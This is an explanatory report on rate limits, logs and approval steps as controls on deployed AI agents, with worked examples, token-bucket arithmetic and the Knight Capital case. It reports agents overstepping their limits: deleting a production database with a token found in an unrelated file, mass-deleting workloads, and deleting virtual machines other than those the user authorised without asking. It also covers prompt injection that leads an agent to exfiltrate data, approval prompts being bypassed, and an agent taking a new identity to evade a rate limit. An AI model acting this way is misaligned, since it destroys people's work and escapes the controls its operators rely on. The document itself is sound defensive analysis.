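# Speed limits, interpretability features and human approval as controls on deployed AI systems

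## What the three controls are and what each is meant to guarantee

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending payments. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the expense system. Each request the agent makes to a program outside the model, such as the expense system, is a tool call, and tool calls are the unit for counting an agent's actions. The deployer is the organisation or person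 who puts the agent to use. If a firm has Claude file its staff's expenses, the firm is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer.

Deployers have three main controls over an agent at work. A speed limit caps how many actions a system may take, how much money it may spend or how far it may move in a given time. For example, an email agent may be limited to twenty messages an hour. An interpretability feature is any part of a product that shows people or monitoring programs what the system is doing or why, such as the running list of steps that many agents display on screen. A human approval step pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. OpenAI's safety document for its browser-using agent, Operator, gives the example of buying shoes. The agent may search the shops and go to the checkout by itself, but the user must confirm the purchase.

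In this report, a "speed limit" restricts how fast a deployed system acts, not how fast AI is developed. A "feature" is a part of a product, although interpretability researchers also use the word for a pattern in a model's internal activity.

### Speed limits

A speed limit is meant to bound the harm an agent can do before someone stops it. Suppose an agent can take at most *r* actions an hour, each action can do at most *h* of harm, and someone needs *T* hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The harm before the stop cannot exceed *r* × *T* × *h*. For example, if a shop's agent can issue ten refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and a supervisor notices a fault and stops the agent within three hours, the shop can lose at most $6,000. Without the speed limit, the same fault could produce thousands of refunds before anyone noticed.

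The bound holds only if something outside the model enforces it. A sentence in the agent's instructions asking it to go slowly is a request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws this line clearly: instructions, training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while boundaries in its environment fix what it can do. Enforcement need not be elaborate. A code sample in Anthropic's developer documentation ends an agent's run after 20 turns, and the program around the model keeps the count. (That sample caps the length of a run and not its pace, but the principle is the same.)

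The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A speed limit on commands might not have slowed the operation, because a single command can reach every pod. A limit of ten pods a minute would have stretched it over more than three hours.

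Finally, a cap on calls limits harm only if harm grows with the number of calls, and sometimes it does not. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, the deletion took a single request, so no cap above zero would have helped. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, pointed out that the coding tool's built-in instructions and his own project's rules both contained relevant prohibitions, and that both failed at once. Both were text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced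 them.

### Interpretability features

The interpretability features of an AI product supply evidence about the system, but they prevent nothing until a person or a program acts on that evidence. They include logs, plans, explanations, the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer, and the scores of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These features are like a speedometer, which gives a driver a better reading of speed than the senses do but doesn't slow the car. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the speedometer as an example of a device that makes supervision possible.

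Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether overseers have the right information, can pick out the part that matters, and interpret it correctly. Information that arrives late fails the first of these tests. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which executes code inside an isolated virtual machine. The isolation that contained the agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

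A log can also be prompt, complete and accurate and still fail to reveal data theft. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Anthropic warns that if those instructions lead the agent to send data to an outsider, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. That entry looks the same as one for ordinary work, so a deployer who wants to detect theft has to record more, such as what the agent had just read or whose account received the data.

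### Approval steps

An approval step guarantees that a person had the chance to refuse, but not that they noticed a reason to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object to treating the two as the same, writing that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". One cause of unreliable oversight is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve.

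Even the modest guarantee can fail if the system acts before the user answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this type in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the most direct case, the program read a project's settings file at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder. An attacker who had planted a command in that file could therefore run it on the user's machine without approval. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait to read such files until the user had accepted.

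Human approval is also a weak control when the approver cannot judge the action or block it. Gaube and colleagues require that an overseer understand when to act and have the power to do so. A junior clerk may spot a wrong payment but lack the authority to block it, while a director with full authority may be unable to read the command on the screen. Anthropic cites this lack of understanding as its reason for treating two products differently. Claude Code asks its users for approval because most of them are developers who can read shell commands. Most Cowork users are not, so the company preferred a fixed boundary to asking them a question they could not judge.

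| Control | What it guarantees | Condition | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | An upper bound on harm before someone responds | A program outside the model enforces it, it counts the right thing, and harm grows with the count | One action does all the damage |
| Interpretability feature | Evidence of what the system is doing or why | The evidence is accurate and timely, and a person or program acts on it | The log shows a normal, authorised call |
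| Approval step | A person had the chance to refuse | The action waits, and the person has the knowledge, time and authority to refuse | The person approves without noticing the problem |

### How the controls depend on one another

Manheim and Homewood use "speed mismatches" for cases where harm arrives faster than a control can react or, where people are involved, faster than they can understand and respond. Noticing, understanding and acting must together take less time than the harm takes to arrive. A speed limit delays the harm, and an interpretability feature reduces the time people need to notice and understand it. An approver needs both, because they can't judge an action if they have only two seconds to read a clear account of it, or if they have an hour but can't interpret the command.

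A speed limit also depends on someone noticing the fault, because it slows the loss but doesn't stop it. The refund agent described earlier can lose $2,000 an hour until somebody looks. Its losses are limited to $6,000 only because a report or alert leads a supervisor to see the fault within three hours.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. (Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues include people who label data or give feedback on a system's output.)

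One product can put the user both in the loop and on the loop. According to OpenAI's safety document for a later version of its computer-using agent, the model asks the user before it submits a purchase or sends an email, which puts the user in the loop. On certain high-risk sites, including email, the user must also keep watching the agent in Watch Mode, which puts the user on the loop. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent lists the same two safeguards. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, users can also see that agent's reasoning and a trace of its actions, and can pause or stop it at any time.

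A speed limit has to do different things in the two arrangements. With a human in the loop, each action waits for approval, so a slow reviewer delays the work without making it less safe. The reviewer can still be strained by the number of prompts, since sixty an hour leave only a minute for each, even if the reviewer does nothing else. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting, so someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had at most nine seconds to see the deletion coming, understand what it meant and press the stop button.

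Deployers cannot assume that a product offers either arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. The documentation described a watch mode for five agents, a detailed trace of actions with the model's visible reasoning for ten, and a way to pause or stop the agent for twenty. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Approval varied by type of product. Command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as file edits, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The index did not test the products, so some features may exist but be undocumented.

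### Control and oversight

Laws and standards call for "human oversight", often without specifying whether the overseer should stop harm or find it afterwards. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational measures that take effect before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what the system has done or is part of policy and governance. It detects failures, corrects them, or creates incentives to avoid future ones. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control.

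Speed limits and approval steps are controls in this sense. A log is a tool of oversight if an auditor reads it later, but it becomes part of a control if a program reads it as the agent works and halts the agent at a warning sign. Auditors commonly call all three measures "controls", which is harmless as long as everyone remembers which ones can stop an action.

The line between oversight and control is not perfectly sharp, as the paper acknowledges. In its example, a human inspector at the end of a production line can be described as oversight of an automated factory or as a control inside a larger system that includes both factory and inspector. A live watcher is just as hard to classify. It is probably more useful to ask whether the intervention comes before the harm or, failing that, whether anyone can easily undo the harm. Banks catch some fraud only after the payment and then reverse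 it, so late detection works tolerably well for them. It would not have worked for PocketOS, because its backups were lost along with the database.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any reviewer, human or automated, tells harmful actions from harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the remaining share. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer flags or stops. Both the catch rate and the false alarm rate are needed to judge a reviewer, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, which makes the agent useless, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

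We can't calculate either number from an approval rate. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so we can't tell from that figure how many dangerous ones users approve. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. Anthropic planted a dangerous command and showed it to 1,053 paid testers, of whom 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent.

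When harmful actions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Anthropic at one point reported a miss rate of 17 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent for the automated reviewer in Claude Code. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, a reviewer with those rates stops about 17 of the 20 and lets 3 through. It also stops about 40 harmless actions, so about seven in ten of its alarms are false, and a person who has to look into each one will spend most of their time on harmless actions.

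A catch rate applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. To account for this, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If 80 per cent of harmful actions come up for review, the reviewer refuses half of those, and the agent reaches the same result by another route after one refusal in ten, then review prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of the harmful actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's automated reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the reported 17 per cent, largely because the agent could do damage through file edits that the reviewer never examined.

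## Deciding which control an action needs

Deployers should choose controls for each action separately, because the same agent may read a thousand files harmlessly and then delete a database. The first step is to list every action the system can take. The deployer then answers four questions about each one:

1. Can the agent undo the action?
2. How much damage does one mistake do?
3. How much damage do many mistakes do?
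4. Would anyone notice a mistake, and how soon?

The list should cover every action the agent's tools and credentials allow, which is often far more than its job requires. One tool can allow thousands of actions. According to AWS's *Tools* documentation page, every session on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, includes a tool that runs shell commands and a tool that edits files unless the developer restricts them. A shell command can delete a folder, stop a server or send a request to another company's service, so the deployer has to list those actions and not just "shell".

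If one mistake would do serious damage, or nobody could reverse it, the action should wait for a person's approval. If one mistake would do little harm but many would do serious harm, a speed limit fits better. If a mistake would go unnoticed, the deployer needs either an alert that reveals it or a person who checks the action beforehand. If a mistake would be minor, reversible and easy to notice, the action needs only a log entry.

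Software then has to sort the actions while the agent runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed rules for this. A language model that has read the same web pages and files as the agent is unreliable for this task, because an attacker's text in them could lead it to label a dangerous request as low-risk. As a baseline, AWS suggests allowing reads without approval and having one reviewer approve each low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders get stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a confirmation through a separate channel.

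### The undo test and the second key

Sachin Malhotra, who works on the systems that test and merge code at Anthropic, combines the first two questions into an "undo test" in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). The test is whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself, and how bad the result is if it gets the action wrong. If the agent can restore the state and the damage is tolerable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise the action needs a "second key", a permission that someone other than the agent holds, and a record of why that person used it.

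Malhotra's example is a feature flag, a switch that turns a software feature on for a chosen share of users. The agent may turn a feature on for everyone in the test and staff versions, watch for bug reports and turn it off again. It may also propose releasing the feature to customers, but the release requires a production key that the agent does not have.

A second key is stronger than an ordinary approval prompt. An agent may never trigger the prompt if it finds another route to the same action, but every route fails without the key. That protection disappears if somebody leaves the key where the agent can find it.

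The undo test includes the words "by itself", so an action fails if a supplier's engineers need two days to recover the data, even if they succeed. Restoring a setting may also not reverse the effects of the change. For example, an agent can correct a wrong price in a shop within seconds, but the shop may still have to honour orders placed in the meantime.

### Loud and quiet failures

Malhotra also sorts actions by whether a mistake would be easy to notice. Software teams run automated tests on every code change and sometimes skip a test that is giving trouble. If an agent wrongly re-enables a skipped test, the failure is loud, because the test fails, the dashboard turns red and an engineer skips it again. If the agent wrongly skips a useful test, the failure is quiet, because every check stays green while a bug reaches customers. Malhotra's team therefore lets the agent re-enable tests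 but leaves skipping them to the engineer on call.

Both changes take seconds to reverse, so the undo test alone would not distinguish them. But an undo helps only once someone knows it is needed. OpenAI found a similar case when it tested Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The agent made 13 troublesome errors, and a user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including a medication reminder with the wrong date. Anyone can correct a reminder, but the user may not discover the mistake until after missing a dose.

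Deployers can sometimes expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a daily message listing every newly skipped test would give engineers a chance to catch a mistaken skip before the next release.

### Confirmation, supervision and refusal in OpenAI's products

Before releasing its Operator agent in January 2025, OpenAI sorted the agent's tasks and actions by severity and ease of reversal. Some actions needed the user's confirmation, and some sites required watch mode, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks, such as bank transfers and share trading.

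Operator's confirmations and refusals both depended on the model recognising a risky action. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it, so it missed about one in twelve. In a separate test, it refused 94 per cent of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn too. The help page for ChatGPT agent now directs users to ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the new product's browser asks for confirmation before actions that may be hard to undo or that create a financial, legal or other commitment. Its tasks can continue in the background after the user leaves the conversation, whereas watch mode required the user to stay.

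Users of ChatGPT Work also decide which sites the agent may open. By default, it asks about each one, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. Users can instead let ChatGPT vet sites itself or allow them all, though OpenAI discourages the last option. Permission to open a site does not cover what the agent does there. Notebookcheck reports that the user confirms each booking and payment.

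OpenAI still relies partly on written instructions to make its models ask for confirmation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes office tasks designed to tempt a model into errors such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Adding a written confirmation policy cut the rate of these errors from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer who cannot accept the remaining errors needs a program outside the model to hold the action back.

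### Confirmation and handing back in Amazon's products

In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, the developer decides which actions need confirmation. The service pauses whenever the agent tries to take one of them. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the user then sees the proposed action and confirms or denies it.

The request for confirmation includes the exact values the agent intends to use, and these can matter as much as the type of action. OpenAI reports that a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find machines with those names, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. A request listing the actual machines would have given the user a chance to notice the substitution.

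The other option in Bedrock Agents is return of control, in which the agent hands the proposed action back to the customer's application. The application can then reject the action, or check it, change it or show it to a person before carrying it out. This suits a firm that already has its own rules, such as a spending limit for each department.

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026 and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic, though existing agents still run. AWS recommends AgentCore as the replacement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* lists "inline functions" as the equivalent of return of control. The agent pauses when it calls such a function, and the customer's code decides what happens next.

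Developers still have to choose the right action to pause. In AWS's sample code, the agent calls a function named "approve_purchase" to request a person's approval. This protects the customer's money only if the agent cannot pay without calling that function. It is safer to make the purchase itself the function that AgentCore hands back, so that the agent cannot buy anything without going through the customer's code.

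### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion at PocketOS, a car rental software company, shows how much the choice of control matters. Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the company's system meant for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit in which the cloud provider Railway stores data.

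The agent needed a token, which is a password for programs, to do this, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

The deletion also erased the backups in the same volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

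A cap on the number of calls would not have stopped a single request, but four other measures might have helped, in different ways.

**Narrower credentials** could have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the call. However, the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work (an account, a workspace, a project or one environment within it), not in what they can do there. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, even the narrowest might have let the agent delete the live data. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Security engineers call this principle least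 privilege, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

**Separate backups** would have limited the loss to whatever had changed since the last backup, though they would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. The token that can delete the original must not be able to delete the backups. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, but PocketOS could not restore from them itself and had to wait for Railway.

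**Delayed deletion** would have saved the data. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers requested through its website, but it carried out requests from programs immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and an employee explained this difference in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to cancel the deletion. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs. According to its *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, it now freezes the volume and emails administrators a link that cancels the deletion. PocketOS would still have gone offline until someone used the link.

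**An approval step** would have helped only if the agent could not bypass it and the approver was attentive. The agent sent its request straight to Railway, bypassing the website's confirmation. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. The approver would still have had to realise that a volume identified by a string of letters and digits held the live database.

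Delayed deletion looks like the best single remedy here, because it would have worked even if nobody had foreseen the danger or judged the request correctly. It also changes the answer to the first of the four questions, since a deletion that someone can cancel for two days is not yet irreversible when the agent requests it. Deployers should look for ways to make an action reversible before they add an approval step, and keep approval for actions they cannot make reversible.

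### An agent that makes 400 calls a day

Suppose an agent maintains a company's cloud systems and makes 400 tool calls a day. Of these, 380 only read information and 20 change or delete something. The agent can reverse 19 of the 20, but nobody can reverse the other, which permanently deletes an old backup.

| Group | Calls a day | Example | Result of a mistake | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 380 | Checking how busy a server is | Systems stay as they were, but secrets may leak | No approval; a log; credentials that exclude passwords and customer data |
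| Reversible changes | 19 | Giving a server more memory | An alert reveals the fault and the agent restores the old setting | No approval within a speed limit; a log and alerts |
| Irreversible changes | 1 | Permanently deleting an old backup | The data is gone, and nobody may notice until they need it | A second key held by a person; a log of the decision and the reason |

Reads need restrictions too. The PocketOS agent found its token by reading a file, and AWS's baseline would have allowed that read without approval.

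The table also holds only if an alert reveals any mistake among the 19 reversible changes. If the agent switched off an alarm by mistake, no alert would reveal it, because everything would look normal until the alarm was needed. A change like that should require a person's approval, even though the agent could reverse it in seconds.

AWS's baseline is stricter and sends all 20 daily changes to a reviewer. That makes 600 requests over 30 days, compared with 30 under the assignment in the table. AWS warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping, and a reviewer who gets 20 requests a day can easily miss the one that matters. The stricter baseline still makes sense for a new agent until the deployer has tested that the agent can reverse each of the other 19 changes.

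## Setting a speed limit

An agent allowed to make 19 reversible changes a day without approval needs a mechanism to enforce that limit. A common one is the token bucket, which allows a burst of work and then holds the agent to a steady pace.

### How a token bucket works

A program outside the agent keeps a count of permits. Engineers call these permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the password-like token that the PocketOS agent found.

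1. The counter starts at *b* permits, which is also the most it can hold.
2. Each action uses up one permit.
3. The program adds permits at a steady rate of *r* an hour until the counter is back at *b*.
4. When no permits are left, the program refuses the next action, and the agent has to wait for a new permit.

Over any period of *T* hours, the agent can use the permits available at the start (at most *b*) and those that arrive during the period (at most *rT*), so it can take at most *b* + *rT* actions. The earlier bound on harm, *r* × *T* × *h*, becomes (*b* + *rT*) × *h*, where *h* is again the most harm one action can do.

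A deployer chooses *b* and *r* based on the damage it can tolerate and the time people need to respond. The shop with the refund agent accepted a possible loss of $6,000 over three hours, which is 30 refunds at the maximum of $200 each, so *b* + 3*r* can be at most 30. A bucket that holds 10 permits and refills at 10 an hour would allow 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 refunds, or $8,000. A bucket that holds 6 permits and refills at 8 an hour would stay within the limit.

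*T* should be the longest likely response time, not the average. If the agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., *T* is 14 hours, and the same bucket allows 118 refunds, or $23,600. The shop could stop the refill overnight, pay someone to be on call, or cap unattended refunds at $50. The cap would cut *h* to a quarter, so the agent could issue four times as many refunds for the same possible loss.

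A counter that resets every hour is simpler than a token bucket, but it lets an agent take twice the hourly limit in quick succession. With a limit of 20 actions an hour, the agent could take 20 at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00.

### The cleanup agent

Malhotra describes an accident at Anthropic that a token bucket would have contained. A cleanup agent was deleting workloads (jobs and programs on a computing cluster) that appeared to be unused. One step in its chain of commands returned nothing, which removed the filter for unused workloads, so the deletion matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training runs that may not have saved their progress.

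The agent was deleting more than two workloads a second. With a bucket that held 20 permits and refilled at 20 an hour, it would have run out of permits in about nine seconds. The refill over the whole 90 seconds would have added only half a permit, so the agent would have stopped at 20 deletions, a tenth of the actual number.

The agent would not have stopped permanently, because a new permit would have arrived every three minutes. It could have reached 40 deletions in an hour and all 200 in nine hours. The limiter therefore needs to alert someone when the bucket is empty. For an action like deletion, a circuit breaker, which halts the agent until a person restarts it, is safer still, because an agent that tries to delete its twenty-first workload within ten seconds is more likely to be malfunctioning than to have that many to delete.

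People get tired of restarting things, which is the argument for letting the limit refill by itself. Malhotra prefers a refilling limit because routine cleanup continues without anyone filing a request for more access. That seems right for changes the agent can undo. For deletions of other people's work, an occasional unnecessary restart is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the work.

After the accident, a neighbouring team at Anthropic added a check to the cluster to cap deletions per hour. It counts deletions separately for each kind of resource and each namespace (a named compartment of the cluster), so a team can set different limits for each. Malhotra suggests allowing more deletions in the caller's own namespace than in a shared one.

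But separate allowances can add up to a weak limit. The 200 workloads averaged about ten per affected engineer. If each engineer had been given a separate namespace with an allowance of 20 deletions, all 200 deletions could have gone through. So the agent also needs a limit on its total deletions across the cluster.

### What to count

The speed limit for the cleanup agent should cap the number of workloads it deletes, not the number of commands it runs. For a purchasing agent, the limit should cap spending, and for an agent that calls an expensive model, it should cap computation.

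Some agents need more than one kind of limit. Amazon's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces limits on the gateway of AgentCore, a checkpoint between agents and the tools and models they use. For each user, a deployer can cap the number of requests, the amount of text a model processes, and the time connections stay open. Amazon offers all three because agents run up costs in different ways. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests. One that reasons at length makes few requests but processes a lot of text, while a long research task may hold a connection open with hardly any traffic.

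These limits apply per second or per minute, so they contain sudden bursts of activity but not harm that builds up slowly. An agent held to ten requests a minute can still make 4,800 in an eight-hour night. To address slow accumulation, Amazon has added policies that take into account everything an agent has done in a session. Such a policy can total the agent's spending and block any purchase that would exceed the budget. Suppose purchases above $500 need approval and an agent places 40 orders of $450 each. It spends $18,000 without approval. A session budget of $2,000 would block the fifth order. If the agent can start a new session and get a new budget, the deployer would also need a daily limit.

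GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, limits how many other agents an agent can start. Its service for running agents in code projects allows one new agent per run by default. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains the low limit with an example in which one workflow starts three agents and each of those starts three more. After ten rounds, the newest generation alone would have 59,049 agents. With the default limit, each round adds only one agent.

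GitHub also waits ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between starts of other workflows, and users cannot turn these delays off. The delays spread out bursts, but ten seconds still allows 360 assignments an hour, so the maximum of one does more to contain a runaway chain. A third limit ends an agent's run after 20 minutes unless the developer changes the setting. The agent has read-only permission, and its write requests go through a separate step that checks and counts them.

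### Whose allowance it is

Every limit of this kind applies to an identity, such as a user, an agent or a session. If the agent can choose its own identity, it can get a new allowance by switching to a new one. In Malhotra's example, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" calls itself "Sachin two" and starts again.

At Anthropic, a proxy therefore identifies each agent, and the agents never identify themselves. The proxy is a program that runs beside each session and relays all the agent's requests to the outside. It holds the real credentials and stamps every request with the identity of the agent and its session. When the agent starts a job on the cluster, the cluster labels the job with the same identity. Any further jobs which that job starts inherit the label, so an agent can't get around its limit by delegating work.

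Even if every session identifies itself honestly, a limit on each session doesn't cap the total number of deletions. If someone starts 30 sessions and each has a burst of 20 deletions, they can delete 600 workloads before the first refill. A deployer who runs many copies of an agent needs a limit on the group as well as on each copy.

People sometimes have a good reason to exceed a limit, such as when they are shutting down an old system. The deletion cap at Anthropic has a bypass for such cases, but it does not work inside an agent's session. The agent can only ask a person to run the command. Agents often work with a person's credentials, as the cleanup agent did with Malhotra's, so if the bypass had depended on credentials alone, the agent could have used it too.

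GitHub's defaults are looser. A project can limit each user to a maximum of between one and ten workflow runs in a window of up to three hours. By default, the limit exempts everyone with write access to the project, including administrators. This is sensible for stopping strangers from flooding a public project, but it could exempt exactly the accounts through which a runaway agent would do the most damage. A project that wants to contain such an agent should empty the list of exempt roles.

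### Alarms on the total

A speed limit blocks actions above a certain pace, but it doesn't check whether the actions below that pace make sense together. Malhotra's team therefore also monitors totals. One of its agents investigates failed tests and opens a discussion thread for each failure. One morning, the number of new threads per hour rose far above normal, and an alarm alerted the engineer on duty. Each thread was reasonable by itself, because a test had failed. But dozens of the failures had the same error message, and a single infrastructure fault was causing them all.

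The team fixed this by telling the agent, in the text it reads before starting work, to look for a common cause before opening separate threads. The agent did so the next time the pattern occurred. Malhotra estimates that an instruction like this works about 80 per cent of the time. That's good enough for preventing redundant threads, which waste some attention, but not for preventing deletions.

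An alarm on a total goes off after at least some of the actions have happened, so it suits actions where mistakes do little harm. It also needs a baseline, which a new agent doesn't have, so the deployer has to guess the first threshold and adjust it after a few weeks of ordinary work.

### Knight Capital

Runaway software is an old problem in share trading. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Knight had limits, but nothing enforced them. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firm.

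The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had bought or sold the full amount. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, the firm installed new software that reused the switch that had turned on the old function. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending out smaller ones.

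Knight's program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 orders, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC's order instead gives 4 million as the number of executions, meaning completed trades. Knight traded 397 million shares, or roughly 147,000 a second, and eventually lost about $170,000 for every second the fault lasted.

A simple cap on orders per second might not have helped much. The program normally handled one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so a cap high enough for a busy morning's legitimate orders could also have let many bad ones through. Two other limits would have suited the program better.

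One control is a limit on the ratio of orders sent to orders received. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the two. Knight's program had received 212 orders, so even a limit of 100 sent for each one received would have stopped it at 21,200. The same kind of limit works for agents. A support agent that has received 50 complaints and issued 900 refunds has almost certainly gone wrong, even if it has stayed within its hourly limit.

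The other is a limit on the firm's exposure. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. Those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost at once.

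Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

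If people must understand a fault before they may stop the system, *T* includes the time it takes to diagnose the fault, which nobody can predict. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A deployer can shorten *T* considerably with a rule that whoever sees the alarm must stop the agent before investigating.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

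Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of accident, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. In its explanation of the rule, the SEC (2010) imagined a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's program sent orders one and a half times as fast and ran for 45 minutes.

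The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market in these cases:

- The order would take the customer or the broker above a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Its price or size is outside appropriate bounds, either by itself or together with other orders over a short period.
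- It appears to duplicate another order.
- It would break a legal requirement that applies before an order goes out.

The broker must keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. It can't rely on a customer's promise to behave. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Knight had done a review and concluded that it complied. But according to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and Knight did not consider what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

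FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms still have not set reasonable limits on orders before they go out. It has also found firms that exempted certain types of order from their price checks, and firms that relied on a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. A deployer could easily make the last mistake with the limits built into an agent platform.

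### Halting a whole market

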